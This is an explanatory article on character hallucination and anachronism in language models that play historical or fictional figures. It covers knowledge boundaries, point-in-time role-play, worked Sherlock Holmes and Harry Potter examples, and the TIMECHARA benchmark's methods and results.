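# Anachronism and out-of-character knowledge when language models play historical or fictional characters

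## What it means for a character to know too much

People use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to talk with characters from novels, question historical figures and write dialogue for games. A model can imitate a person's manner and still mention something that person could not know. *TIMECHARA* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that plays Harry Potter in his fifth year at Hogwarts and mentions his marriage to Ginny Weasley, which is still years away. The same remark would be correct from Harry at age 37. *Character-LLM* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a historical example in which someone asks a person from ancient Rome how to write Python, a modern programming language, and the Roman starts coding when he ought to be confused.

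Both replies may be accurate. Harry does eventually marry Ginny, and the Roman's code may run, but neither character could know this at the moment he is speaking. Researchers call this fault *character hallucination*: a role-playing model produces a statement that its character could not know or that contradicts the character's history, even if the statement is true. A character's *knowledge boundary* separates what it could know at a given moment from what it could not. *Out-of-character knowledge* is information that the model has but the character, at that moment, does not. A fact, word or attitude from later than the character's time is also an *anachronism*.

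### How role-play prompting works

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The text the model receives when it answers is its *context*.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains the two steps that turn this procedure into a conversation partner. The developer builds a system that alternates the model's output with the user's messages, and places a text that the user does not see before the conversation. That hidden text sets the scene, describes the part and often includes sample dialogue. In a current product it is usually an instruction such as "You are Harry Potter, a fifth-year student at Hogwarts", perhaps with a page of biography.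 The model then continues the text with what such a person would plausibly say, based on the novels, biographies, interviews and other documents in its training data.

The instruction to play Harry changes which continuations are probable, but it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned. It doesn't load Harry's memories or close off the rest of the model's knowledge. Shanahan and colleagues therefore distinguish the simulator from the characters it simulates, and point out that the simulator's capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of all the characters it can produce. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare the language model to an author who has to model the minds of the characters in a story. The comparison fits because an author who has planned the ending still has to write lines in chapter ten for a character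 who hasn't lived through that ending.

An instruction to play a character also leaves much unspecified. Shanahan and colleagues describe a model as keeping a range of characters in play, all consistent with the text so far, rather than settling on one well-defined character at the start, and this range narrows or shifts as the conversation goes on. "You are Harry Potter" fits the schoolboy and the married man equally well. If a user then asks about his wife, the married man becomes more likely, whether or not anyone intended that. The question pushes the model in that direction even when the instruction names the school year.

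That account concerns models that have only been trained to predict text. Developers train commercial chatbots further by reinforcing helpful and accurate replies, and Shanahan and colleagues were unsure how well their account applies after this training. Marks and colleagues argue that it largely still applies, because the further training refines one character, the helpful assistant, and the model can still simulate many others. They do not claim that this explains everything a chatbot does. If they are roughly right, role-play has a built-in conflict, because the assistant is trained to give the correct answer even when the character it is playing, such as a fifth-year pupil, shouldn't know it.

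### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the context

When a character knows too much, the excess knowledge can come from the model's weights or from its context. The reply may look the same either way, but the remedies differ.

A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it learned in training and holds in its weights. For a famous novel, this can be close to the whole text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes giving Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta offers for download, the first line of the first Harry Potter book and letting it continue from its own output. The model produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), by the same researchers, calls this an extreme instance, and the result concerns one model and one book of the series. But a model can name the woman Harry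 marries with far less than word-for-word recall.

A character can also know too much because of information in the model's prompt. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) describes a game character who knows no Spanish but is within earshot of two mechanics. They are speaking Spanish, and one sentence gives away that the warehouse is the hiding place of a mirror. Asked by a companion about the conversation, the character brings up the mirror and where it is. The game's software had given the model a record of the scene, including who could hear whom and which languages each character spoke, and the record contained the Spanish sentence, which the model could read even though the character could not understand it. Zhang suggests that this habit may come from fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader and reports what a character failed to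 notice. If so, continuing a scene with full knowledge of it would be the task most familiar from the training text.

With characters from books, the two routes often operate together. Many systems use *retrieval*, which means they search a store of text for relevant passages and add them to the context before the model answers. If all the characters share a store that holds the whole novel, any character can receive any passage. *Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a character's use of true facts from outside its perspective "factual overreach", and traces it to both shared retrieval and parametric knowledge. In the paper's example, Inspector Lestrade, the policeman of the Sherlock Holmes stories, confirms a correct deduction that Holmes made at Baker Street, although Lestrade was not in the room. This is character hallucination but not anachronism, because the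 deduction does not come from after Lestrade's time.

A builder controls the context, so the system can leave out passages from later chapters. It can also replace the Spanish sentence with a note that two mechanics said something in Spanish, so that the model has no sentence to repeat. But the end of *Harry Potter* is in the model's weights, and deleting text from the prompt does not remove it. The builder has to instruct the model to hold the knowledge back, train it to do so, check its replies before the user sees them, or choose a different model.

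A character's excess knowledge can come from the model's weights or from its context, and which matters more depends on the character. The model has not memorised the plot of an unpublished game, so a newly invented character's secrets can leak only through the context, though the weights can still give a medieval blacksmith knowledge of smartphones. The weights are the main risk for Marie Curie, while both sources are risks for Harry Potter. Carefully filtering the passages given to the model does not prevent leaks in his case, because the model can recall what the filter removed. The source of a leak can often be found by removing the suspect passage and asking again. If the fact still appears in the answer, the weights can supply it.

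### Where the term comes from, and how it differs from ordinary hallucination

Shao and colleagues introduced the term "character hallucination" in 2023, in a project that trained separate models to play figures such as Beethoven, Cleopatra and Lord Voldemort. They observed that training on an enormous body of text gives a model knowledge of more fields than any ordinary person has. They used the term for cases where a model reveals knowledge that does not fit the character's identity and era, which makes the performance less believable. Ahn and colleagues took up the term a year later and tied it to the character's position on a timeline, using the example of Julius Caesar talking about his favourite movie. They also counted mistakes about the character's own past, such as misremembering an event or who took part in it, so the term covers some plain errors as well as true facts that the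 character should not know.

Hallucination usually means that a model states something false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes hallucinations as "overconfident, plausible falsehoods" and gives a typical case: three popular models were each wrong about the title of the computer scientist Adam Kalai's dissertation. Those models made up a fact they lacked, whereas the problem in the Harry Potter example is that the model uses a fact it has.

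*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the meaning of "hallucination" has changed. Researchers who worked on automatic summaries used the word for any statement that the source document did not support, even a true one. The paper proposes that every use of the word presupposes a reference world, which specifies what counts as true for the task, and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in that world. Suppose the context says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where he lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, but someone who studies general question answering would not.

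Role-play fits this scheme if the reference world includes what each character has seen, heard and learned, as well as what has happened. Events alone are enough to show that "Ginny is my wife" is false when a fifth-year says it. But Lestrade's confirmation of the deduction is true in his world when he gives it, so a judge who has only a list of true facts about the story will pass it. The false claim is the implied one, that Lestrade is in a position to know.

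Because of this difference, some standard remedies for hallucination work differently for characters. Developers often reduce hallucination by retrieving accurate sources, but an accurate source about the wrong chapter makes the problem worse by supplying facts the character should not know. An assistant should use *abstention*, a reply that it does not know or cannot answer, when the model lacks the fact, whereas a character should abstain when the character lacks it, even if the model could answer correctly. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into two abilities that factual accuracy does not guarantee: recognising where the character's knowledge ends, and withholding what the model could say from beyond that point.

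### Who needs the boundary kept

Most role-playing systems of the early 2020s let a character draw on its entire story. Ahn and colleagues called such characters omniscient in timeline and coined *point-in-time role-play* for the alternative, playing a character as of one chosen moment in its story or life. They gave three reasons for wanting it. A character who does not know their own fate draws users further into the story and makes them curious about what comes next. Someone who has not read the books and is waiting for the television version can talk with Harry Potter without learning the ending. In fan role-play, people play favourite characters from a particular point and invent new events from there, so a partner who keeps referring to the official ending gets in the way. These reasons are based on how people enjoy fiction rather than on measurements of demand, but fans were already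 playing this way before they used language models.

Games need the boundary for a more mechanical reason, since one leaked secret can decide the outcome. Zhang notes that deduction and stealth games depend on some characters not knowing what others know, as do simulations of how information spreads through a group.

Schools and museums have quickly adopted chatbots that play historical characters. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots and AI Are Pushing the Boundaries Across US Classrooms* (2025) describes a teacher who customised a chatbot to answer questions as Elie Wiesel for an eighth-grade class reading *Night*, his Holocaust memoir. Leaked knowledge does a different kind of harm here, because a pupil who is still learning the period may not notice it. The company fobizz, which offers such a tool to schools, warns teachers that its characters will invent things, which is ordinary hallucination,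 and will discuss topics the historical figure could not have known about, which is character hallucination. Attitudes can leak as well as facts. In NHPR's *WMass AI company uses digital replicas of historical figures to highlight America250* (2026), Brendan Gillis of the American Historical Association said that any Thomas Jefferson produced by AI will carry "a little bit of 2026" with him.

Restricting a character's knowledge can also leave it unable to answer questions it should be able to answer, as a small museum trial shows. *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material* (Engstrøm and Løvlie, 2025) describes using ChatGPT to voice mannequins of striking workers at the Workers' Museum in Copenhagen, designed for visitors aged 13 to 15. All the workers were meant to answer from the museum's historical material. Lars gave a stock reply whenever the material held no answer, while Erik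 had no rule for such cases. Most of the ten testers preferred Erik, including the two museum employees, who had worried beforehand about misinformation. Lars could not say what his favourite food was. A real worker would have known, but the designers had limited Lars to what was in the documents rather than to what such a man would know.

Simulating people of the past for research is the least developed of these uses. Shao and colleagues mention social science as one field where simulated characters could be useful, but they do not single out historical people. This use would require strict limits on what the character knows. If a simulated Londoner of 1913 gives opinions influenced by the war that began in 1914, the answers are not evidence about 1913, and the influence may be too slight for a reader to notice in any single reply.

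### Why most products start with a model that has too much

A builder could in principle train a separate model for each character only on what that character could know, but hardly any product can afford this. *AI YOU Town* (2026), a system of digital personas, uses instructions instead of training because they take effect at once and carry over from one model to another. According to the paper, further training for a persona takes substantial computing power, generalises poorly to other personas and can damage the model's general abilities. Further training also starts from a general model, which already contains knowledge the character should lack.

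Cost is only one obstacle to limiting a model's knowledge to what a character would know. One model usually plays many characters, who should know different things. A fifth-year Harry must not mention the marriage that the 37-year-old Harry must remember, so no single deletion from the weights would suit both. The knowledge is also hard to separate, because a model learns Harry's voice and friendships from the same books, reviews and fan discussions that give away the ending. The model needs that material to write his dialogue, and it needs more training text to converse fluently than one person's life could supply.

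Excess knowledge is easier to avoid when it comes from the context. A game developer may give the full record of a scene to whichever character speaks next because that is simplest to build, but a developer who knows what each character can perceive could give it less.

A model can stay within the limits of a character's knowledge without withholding anything if its training data contains nothing beyond those limits. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that cannot look anything up and whose training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022. Asked for the world champions, it names France, the winners in 2018, as a well-informed person in 2018 would have done. The makers of a *vintage model* apply this principle on purpose by training it from scratch only on text published before a chosen date. This can help with a historical figure, whose knowledge is limited partly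 by date. It helps much less with Harry Potter, because the book that shows him at fifteen and the one that shows him married came out only four years apart, and a model whose training data ended between them would lack most of what people have written about him since.

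## Deciding what the character may know

Before anyone can build or judge a character, someone has to write down what that character could know at one chosen moment. Without such a list a judge cannot recognise character hallucination, because the offending reply may be true, fluent and perfectly in voice. If c is the character and t is the moment, the knowledge boundary encloses the set

K(c, t) = all the facts that c could have learned by t.

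The definition uses "could have learned" because books rarely record when a character learns something. A novel wouldn't usually mention, for example, that a London policeman knows who is on the throne. If we ignore forgetting, the set of things a character could have learned only grows, so a builder who has written it for Harry Potter's fifth year can add to it to get the set for his sixth.

Tang and colleagues built such sets for characters in eight novels. A language model divided each book into scenes and extracted facts as subject, relation and object, such as "Drebber / went to / Euston Station". Each entry also records the scene it came from, the cause if the book gives one, which characters could know the fact, and a written reason for that selection. The researchers then checked the entries against the scenes and corrected or removed the doubtful ones. *A Study in Scarlet*, Arthur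 Conan Doyle's first Sherlock Holmes novel, yielded 904 facts for five characters. No independent readers repeated the labelling, so it is not known how often two careful people would disagree.

### How a fact enters the set

Tang and colleagues distinguish four ways a character can learn a fact. Two require the character to be present. In *direct experience*, the character takes part in an event, and in *observation*, the character perceives it without taking part. In *A Study in Scarlet*, Enoch Drebber travels to Euston Station with his secretary, Joseph Stangerson, while Jefferson Hope secretly follows them. Stangerson knows about the journey from direct experience, and Hope knows about it from observation.

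The other two routes come from the theory of common ground, which concerns what people can assume they share. *Organisational sharing* covers information that is public within a group. In *Around the World in Eighty Days*, Phileas Fogg's photograph hangs in the Reform Club, so members could know about it even if no scene shows them looking at it. *Common knowledge* covers the general background of the story's world, such as the long summer evenings in Tom Sawyer's town. Organisational sharing needs the most care, because members of a group do not know all of each other's secrets.

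The four routes don't include a separate one for being told something. The entry for Drebber's trip to Euston lists only Hope and Stangerson as able to know about it. But by chapter seven Inspector Lestrade of Scotland Yard also knows, and mentions that witnesses saw Drebber and Stangerson at the station. A builder can treat every conversation, letter and newspaper report as a separate event, and count everyone who hears or reads it as knowing what it contains.

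Some characters also work things out from evidence. Holmes tells a constable, John Rance, how Rance walked round the room where he found Drebber's body, knelt beside it and then tried the kitchen door. Rance is alarmed: "It seems to me that you knows a deal more than you should." A judge that allowed only the four routes would have to mark Holmes down for this. What Holmes may know therefore has to include conclusions he could draw from what he has seen. Lestrade had much of the same evidence, but his set should include fewer of those conclusions. Tang and colleagues left detective plots built on unequal information and unreliable narrators for future work.

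### Why a date is not enough

The simplest way to limit what a character knows is to set a cutoff date, but this excludes only later events. In a detective story, the murderer's identity is a fact from the moment of the murder, so a cutoff date alone would let every character name the culprit.

Secrets are the clearest case. In *Dracula*, Lucy Westenra writes in her private diary that she means to imitate her friend Mina by keeping one. Tang and colleagues ask a model playing Dr Seward, who is fond of Lucy, whom she was imitating. The correct reply is that he does not know, because nothing in the book up to that point suggests he has learned it. He can say where his patient Renfield went after escaping, because he helped to find him. Later the characters pool their journals and letters, and Seward's knowledge grows very quickly.

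A character may also not know about an event because they were absent, even if nobody kept it secret. Ahn and colleagues give the example of Harry receiving the Invisibility Cloak at Christmas in his first year. If an interviewer asks his two best friends that day whether they saw it happen, Ron should say yes and Hermione should say no. Hermione may hear about the cloak later, but she still did not see Harry unwrap it. A boundary that records only what each character knows, and not how they learned it, is not enough to distinguish her answer from Ron's.

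The speed of news also matters for historical figures, who should know of an event only from the date when word of it could have reached them. British and American negotiators signed a peace treaty at Ghent on 24 December 1814, but the two armies fought the Battle of New Orleans on 8 January 1815 because the news had not yet crossed the Atlantic. A soldier in that battle should not know about the treaty, even though it was signed two weeks earlier.

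A character may know about something without knowing the name it was given later. A soldier in the trenches in 1916 knows a great deal about the First World War, but he would not call it that, because the name became common only when there was a second. Similarly, Holmes coins the phrase "a study in scarlet" after leaving the murder scene and says it only to Watson, so Lestrade can discuss the case in detail but should not call it that. A builder therefore needs a short list of words to avoid as well as the list of facts.

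What a character knows also has to follow the order in which he experienced events, which may differ from the order in which the book tells them. For their test questions, Tang and colleagues exclude knowledge that the novel introduces only in later scenes. That works well for Lestrade, who learns the solution at about the same time as the reader. But Jefferson Hope, the murderer, confesses only near the end, and the rule, applied literally, would treat him as not knowing about his own crime until then.

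### Inspector Lestrade at Lauriston Gardens

One example is Lestrade at the end of chapter three of *A Study in Scarlet*. Drebber has been found dead in an empty house, 3 Lauriston Gardens. Lestrade and his colleague Gregson have watched Holmes search the room, and Holmes has just told them on his way out that "Rache", the word on the wall, is German for revenge.

| Fact | Could Lestrade know it? | Reason |
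|---|---|---|
| Someone has written "RACHE" on the wall in blood | Yes | Direct experience: he found it himself, by the light of a match |
| Holmes put some grey dust from the floor into an envelope | Yes | Observation: he watched Holmes search the room |
| A constable on his beat saw a light in the house at about two in the morning | Yes | Organisational sharing: the police on the case have this information |
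| Cabs carry passengers around London at night | Yes | Common knowledge |
| Holmes worked out that the man who brought Gregson's letter was a retired sergeant of Marines | No | Absence: this happened at Baker Street, and Lestrade was not there |
| Jefferson Hope, a cab driver, killed Drebber | No | Secret: it is already true, but the police do not learn it until the next day |
| Stangerson dies at Halliday's Private Hotel | No | Future: Hope kills him the next morning |

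A cutoff at this moment would exclude only the last of these facts and leave in Hope's guilt, the one that would ruin the story.

It is sometimes unclear whether a character knows a fact. Gregson tells Holmes in the hall that "we telegraphed" that morning to Cleveland, Drebber's home city, while Lestrade is in the front room and does not hear. The "we" may include Lestrade, and colleagues on a case would normally share such a thing, but Holmes has described the two detectives as jealous rivals. Tang and colleagues discard ambiguous items from their test, which is sensible when judging a model because neither answer is clearly wrong. But a builder whose users may ask such a question has to choose an answer and keep to it.

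Lestrade has also heard several claims that he does not believe. Before leaving, Holmes announced that the murderer was more than six feet tall and smoked a Trichinopoly cigar, and that Drebber died of poison. Lestrade and Gregson exchanged an incredulous smile. The builder should therefore enter the poison in Lestrade's set as "Holmes says that it was poison", so that Lestrade can report the claim without stating it as the established cause of death.

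A character can also hold false beliefs. Before Holmes searched the room, Lestrade was confident that the murderer had been interrupted while writing "Rachel", leaving only "Rache", and that a woman named Rachel would turn out to be involved. If the builder sets the scene at that moment, Lestrade should answer "What does the word mean?" with this mistaken theory, and a correct translation of the German would be a hallucination. A set of facts can't include such errors, so the character sheet needs a separate list of false beliefs, with the point at which the character gives each one up.

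The character would also know many things the novel never mentions, such as what Lestrade had for breakfast. Any answer that suits a London policeman of the period will do. When a builder assumes that a character doesn't know whatever the documents omit, the result is a character like Lars, the museum worker who could not name his favourite food. The boundary should specify which subjects the model may invent answers about freely, and the character then has to remember those answers as facts.

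### Questions about events after the character's death

A builder who sets a character at a particular moment in their life has decided that the character doesn't know about later events. Many historical chatbots are given no such moment. For example, a chatbot may be told only "You are Marilyn Monroe" and then be asked who the 41st president of the United States was. Monroe died in 1962, and the 41st president, George H. W. Bush, took office in 1989.

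Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Incongruence*, treat this as a prompt whose requirements clash, like a request to draw a unicorn with two horns. By default, they assume that the role's lifetime limits its knowledge, so Monroe should answer questions about events before her death and decline questions about later ones. They also accept a second reading, in which the role's knowledge extends beyond its lifetime and the model answers everything as accurately as it would without the role. Some users may prefer a Monroe who lives in the present. They leave open which behaviour is desirable.

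Both readings are reasonable, and the choice depends on the purpose. A teacher who wants pupils to feel how uncertain 1940 was needs a character who knows only what was known then. A museum visitor who asks Marie Curie what she thinks of modern cancer treatment wants an answer that a Curie confined to her own lifetime cannot give. If the builder lets her discuss later developments, it helps to have her acknowledge that they came after her time, for instance by saying that she did not live to see them.

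A reply that mixes the two readings fails under both. In one sample reply that Bai and colleagues discuss, Monroe declines to answer because she died in 1962, then names Bush anyway. In another case, a simulated Marie Curie, asked about the 46th president, did not know, consulted her husband Pierre, who died in 1906, and reported that he had told her it was Joe Biden. Tests can measure how often models abstain when asked about events after a character's death, but they cannot score the replies until someone has decided which reading applies. Bai and colleagues suggest that a model could also ask the user which reading they want. That suits a general chatbot better than a finished exhibit, where the designer should have decided already.

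The lifetime reading has its own weakness because death sets only the outer limit of what someone could know. It lets a nineteenth-century composer know about any event anywhere in the world up to his last day. This may do little harm for a question about American presidents, but the reading has all the faults of a cutoff date for anything secret, distant or recent.

### Attitudes as well as facts

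In January 2023, software engineer Sidhant Chadda released Historical Figures, a phone app that used the language model GPT-3 to imitate more than 20,000 people. The Washington Post's *AI Chatbot Mimics Anyone in History* describes asking the app's version of Heinrich Himmler, who directed the Nazi campaign of genocide, about his legacy. It replied that his actions "went much further than I intended" and that he had come to regret them. In Vice's *An AI Chatbot Connects You With Pol Pot, Jeffrey Epstein and Jesus*, the app's Joseph Goebbels claimed to feel very bad about the persecution of the Jews, and its Stalin wished he had spent more time making sure that Soviet citizens were treated equally. Zane Cooper, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Washington Post that it was as if the figures had all "hired the same PR consultants". The Post pointed out that some of the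 replies expressed regret that the figures themselves never did.

These are reporters' and users' conversations with one early app, so they establish that the fault occurred but not how common it was. They also show that a reply can be out of character without using knowledge the character lacked. Himmler knew what he had ordered, so his apology in the app need not contain any fact from outside his boundary, and a judge who checks only for such facts would pass it. It is still character hallucination because it contradicts his history, and it misleads a pupil more seriously than a wrong date would.

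The model probably gives Himmler a conscience he never showed because it was trained to be a polite and inoffensive assistant. The Forward reports that when a user pointed out that GPT-3 flags controversial content, the app's developer acknowledged this as a limitation. A developer who does not want software to voice Himmler's real opinions would do better to leave him out of the product, or have a narrator describe him, than to invent a conscience for him.

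Researchers differ on whether a character's attitudes should depend on the moment being portrayed. Ahn and colleagues score a character's knowledge against that moment, but they treat personality, including values and convictions, as independent of time. That is tolerable for a schoolboy hero over a few years of a novel, but it works badly for a politician who changed sides. Even Lestrade's attitude to Holmes changes between Lauriston Gardens, where he watches him with some contempt, and the next day, when he comes to Baker Street to consult him. Tang and colleagues come closer to capturing such changes by tying patterns of speech and behaviour to particular situations.

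It seems best to record attitudes in the boundary but to keep them separate from the facts. Two readers can check a fact such as whether Lestrade was in the room, but whether a man felt remorse is a matter of interpretation. Each entry for an attitude should therefore state the attitude, the date, and the letter, speech or scene that supports it. Where the sources don't show what the character thought, he can be reticent, which is better than giving him present-day opinions.

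### What correct ignorance sounds like

The character still has to respond to questions about facts outside the boundary, and a badly worded denial can reveal what the character is not supposed to know. Ahn and colleagues' label for a question about the future requires the character to be unaware of the event and the reply to contain no expression that reveals it.

Grammar often determines whether a character's admission of ignorance reveals the future. A fifteen-year-old Harry can safely say "I do not yet know whom I will marry", since the sentence names no one and any boy who expects to marry one day could say it. "It is not yet known in 1914 that the war will last four years" reveals the war's length, because in ordinary English, saying that someone does not know *that* something is the case implies that it is the case. A character can safely be ignorant of *who*, *when* or *whether*,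 because those words leave the answer open.

A character can also reveal later knowledge by using a name. If a user asks a man in 1925 whether he expects another war and he replies that he knows nothing about a Second World War, he has supplied the name and confirmed the event. A character's explanation for not knowing something can also be an anachronism. Bai and colleagues count "My knowledge is limited, as I passed away in 1962" as abstention, and the reply is reasonable for a Monroe who speaks after her death. But a Monroe living in 1960 cannot know when she will die.

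"I can't tell you that" has a different fault, because it implies that the character is keeping a secret. It suits a character who is hiding something, and in a detective game it shows the player what to ask more about. A pattern of refusals can also reveal facts. If Harry cheerfully dismisses the idea of marrying three other girls but declines to comment on Ginny, the user can guess that he marries her. He should answer all four questions according to how he feels at fifteen.

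People who don't know something seldom just say so. They ask what the speaker means, or they guess, often wrongly. An inspector who expects to find a woman named Rachel is more convincing than one who says he has too little evidence. When asked about the future, a character can express a hope, a fear or a confident misjudgement that people held at the time, so a list of these is worth adding to the character sheet.

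The hardest case is when the user supplies the fact. Ahn and colleagues ask Harry, at the end of his first year, how he felt when he and Ron took the enchanted car to school, which happens at the start of his second. Their model answer begins with Harry saying that he doesn't really know what the interviewer is talking about. He may repeat words from the question, since they tell the user nothing new, but he must not confirm the event or add details to it. If the user insists, Harry can treat this claim about his future as Lestrade treated the poison, as something he has been told but has no reason to believe.

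## Testing a fictional character at a chosen point in the story

The question about the enchanted car comes from TIMECHARA, a test that Ahn and colleagues built to measure how often a model stays within what a character knows at a chosen moment. It contains 10,895 questions for 14 characters from four series: *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. Each character appears at 12 to 25 moments, for a total of 219 combinations of character and moment. The researchers chose famous books partly because large models have learned their plots well. A model can't reveal plot events it never learned, so it could score well on an obscure novel even if it would reveal later events from a famous one.

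### Building the questions

Ahn and colleagues started with 1,037 scenes from *Harry Potter* that other researchers had picked by hand. For the other series, they had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, pick out passages of dialogue. GPT-4 then wrote a one-sentence summary of each scene and listed the characters who were physically present. The researchers checked both and found the lists correct for 97% of the scenes, but they kept only 84% of the summaries, because a usable summary has to identify one moment. For example, they dropped "Harry struggled with casting spells using a blackthorn wand" because he does so repeatedly, which makes it unclear whether a question about it concerns his past or his future.

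The researchers turned the summaries into questions in two ways. They used eighteen templates, such as "Did you see the moment when ...?", to ask about the event as something the character may have experienced. For questions about what the character knows in general, GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the summary as a who, what, when, where, why or how question. It also produced questions with a false premise by changing one detail of the summary, such as the place or the person, or by adding somebody who does not exist. The researchers discarded 14% of the ordinary questions and 22% of those with false premises. Some of the discarded questions contained their own answers, and others had a supposedly false premise that was still true.

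Each moment in a character's life has a book and chapter number. Christmas in Harry's first year, for instance, is book 1, chapter 12. Comparing an event's number with the scene's number shows whether the event is in the character's past or future. For past events, the list of people present shows whether the character was there. A single event can therefore be used for every type of question. The table below uses Harry and Ron's flight to school at the start of their second year, after the barrier at King's Cross station stops them from reaching their train.

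| Type | Who answers, and when | Question | A correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future | Harry, end of first year | How did you feel when Harry and Ron took the enchanted car? | He doesn't know what the interviewer means |
| Past-absence | Hermione, Halloween of second year | The same | She wasn't there, because she was already on the train |
| Past-presence | Ron, Halloween of second year | The same | He describes it as someone who was there |
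| Past-only | Harry, end of second year | Why did Harry and Ron use the car? | They couldn't get through the barrier |
| Past-only, false premise | Harry, end of second year | Why did Harry and Ron consider swimming to Hogwarts? | They never did; they flew |

A past-only question tests whether the character knows about an event, whether or not the character took part in it. Ahn and colleagues wrote false-premise questions only about the past, because a character can't correct a mistake about something that hasn't happened yet.

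For past-only questions the test relies on the date alone, so it has the same weakness as a cutoff date. In one sample that the researchers showed to their human checkers, Hermione is asked on 1 September of her sixth year which rare potion Harry gave Draco Malfoy in the Slytherin compartment. She replies that there was no potion, and that Harry had followed another pupil into the compartment under his Invisibility Cloak to find out what Malfoy was up to. Harry had done this alone, that same day, and the list of people present does not include Hermione. Her reply still passes the test because the event is in her past. Before using a question of this type, a builder who has already drawn up a table like the one for Lestrade should check that the character could have heard about the event by then.

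### Why the judge needs a label

Three characters in the table answer the same question, and a reply that is right for Ron is wrong for Hermione and Harry. The grader therefore has to know when the event happened and who was there. Ahn and colleagues used a *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's replies, because there were too many for people to read. The judge receives a label with each question stating what the character may reveal. Ron's label includes the text of the scene. He may talk about the flight but must not misremember it or say that he was absent. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, works out from the label what the character knows, checks the reply for evidence of other knowledge, and writes out its reasoning before giving a score of 1 or 0.

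Without a label, the judge has to rely on its own memory of the books, including the order of the chapters and who was in each scene. Shao and colleagues had graded their characters that way. To measure the difference, Ahn and colleagues marked 300 of GPT-4 Turbo's replies by hand, then had GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5 grade the same replies with and without labels. Both judges graded closer to the human marks with the labels. They published this comparison as a bar chart without figures, so the exact size of the effect isn't available.

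In a second check, two hired readers graded each reply to 50 of the questions. On average they passed 31.5 of GPT-4 Turbo's 50 replies, while the model judge passed 33. The totals are close, but the judge and the readers may still have disagreed about particular replies. On the 12 absence questions, the judge passed 11 replies and the readers passed 9. The judge was also GPT-4 Turbo, so it was grading its own replies. Anyone who relies on a model judge should repeat this check on their own character, because grading 50 replies takes a person an hour or two.

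A label of this kind covers only the event in the question. Suppose that Harry, at the end of his first year, correctly says he knows nothing about the car but then mentions Dobby, whom he has not yet met. The label does not rule this out, so a judge that follows it strictly will pass the reply.

Ahn and colleagues also had the judge score each reply from 1 to 7 for how well it matched the character's personality, but these scores worked against the purpose of the test. The judge gave lower marks to characters who said that they didn't know about a future event or hadn't been present, and it seemed to favour those who disclosed everything. The researchers tried eight set-ups with GPT-4 Turbo. The one that retrieved passages from the whole series failed most often on future questions, yet it received the highest personality score, 6.55. This is probably because a Harry who talks about his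 wedding gives the judge more to recognise as Harry than one who is puzzled by the question.

A builder who chooses between versions by their personality scores may therefore pick the one that leaks the most knowledge the character shouldn't have, and adding the personality and knowledge scores together would hide the problem. The personality score is also less reliable. When pairs of readers rated the sample answers written for the test, they agreed 90% of the time on whether an answer fitted the character's knowledge but gave the same personality score only 32% of the time.

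### How models scored in 2024

Even the basic prompt in these experiments specified the character, the book and the moment, and included an instruction not to mention anything later and a note that a character who was absent from an event probably doesn't know about it. To limit the cost of grading, Ahn and colleagues sampled 600 questions: 200 future, 100 past-absence, 100 past-presence and 200 past-only, half of which had a false premise. The table gives the percentage of replies that passed.

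| Model | Future | Past-absence | Past-presence | Past-only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 74.0 | 90.0 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.5 | 75.0 | 90.0 | 59.0 | 62.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 41.5 | 44.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 44.5 | 53.0 | 63.0 | 38.0 | 46.8 |

GPT-4o, the newest of the four, failed more than half of the future questions even though the prompt forbade it to mention the future. Its average counts each type in proportion to the number of questions:

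(200 × 46.0 + 100 × 74.0 + 100 × 90.0 + 200 × 65.5) / 600 = 38,700 / 600 = 64.5

A plain average of the four percentages would be 68.9, and weighting them to match the full set of 10,895 questions would give about 69.5. Since the single figure depends so much on the mix of questions, the four separate scores are more useful. Each score on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the differences between GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral on future questions are too small to be meaningful.

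Mistral 7B, a small model, does about as well as GPT-4o on questions about events in the character's future but far worse on events that the character witnessed. It may have learned less of the plot and so have less to reveal. Testing only on future events can't distinguish a model that leaves out a fact it learned from one that never learned it.

False premises caused a different kind of failure. GPT-4 Turbo passed 74% of the ordinary past-only questions but only 44% of those with a false premise. Its most common mistake on past-only questions was to get a person or thing wrong, largely because it accepted a detail about the character's past that the researchers had swapped. Users often misremember plots, so builders can expect such questions even from people who aren't trying to trick the character.

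How far the event lies in the character's future also matters. Ahn and colleagues took 15 questions about the later part of the seventh *Harry Potter* book and put them to Harry or Hermione at the start of each of the seven school years. GPT-4 Turbo passed all 15 when the events were four or more years away and 14 when they were one to three years away, but only 7 when they belonged to the year just beginning. GPT-3.5 passed 7 when the events were six years away and only 1 at the start of the final year. Fifteen questions is a very small sample, but both models' scores dropped by a large amount.

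Some older tests look too easy. Of the 1,307 questions that Shao and colleagues used, 57 concerned the future, and all of those came from a different era or story, such as a question to Beethoven about Python. A model can pass them by detecting that the subject is out of place for the character. A builder learns more from questions about the next few chapters after the chosen point, where the character knows the names and places and only the event is new.

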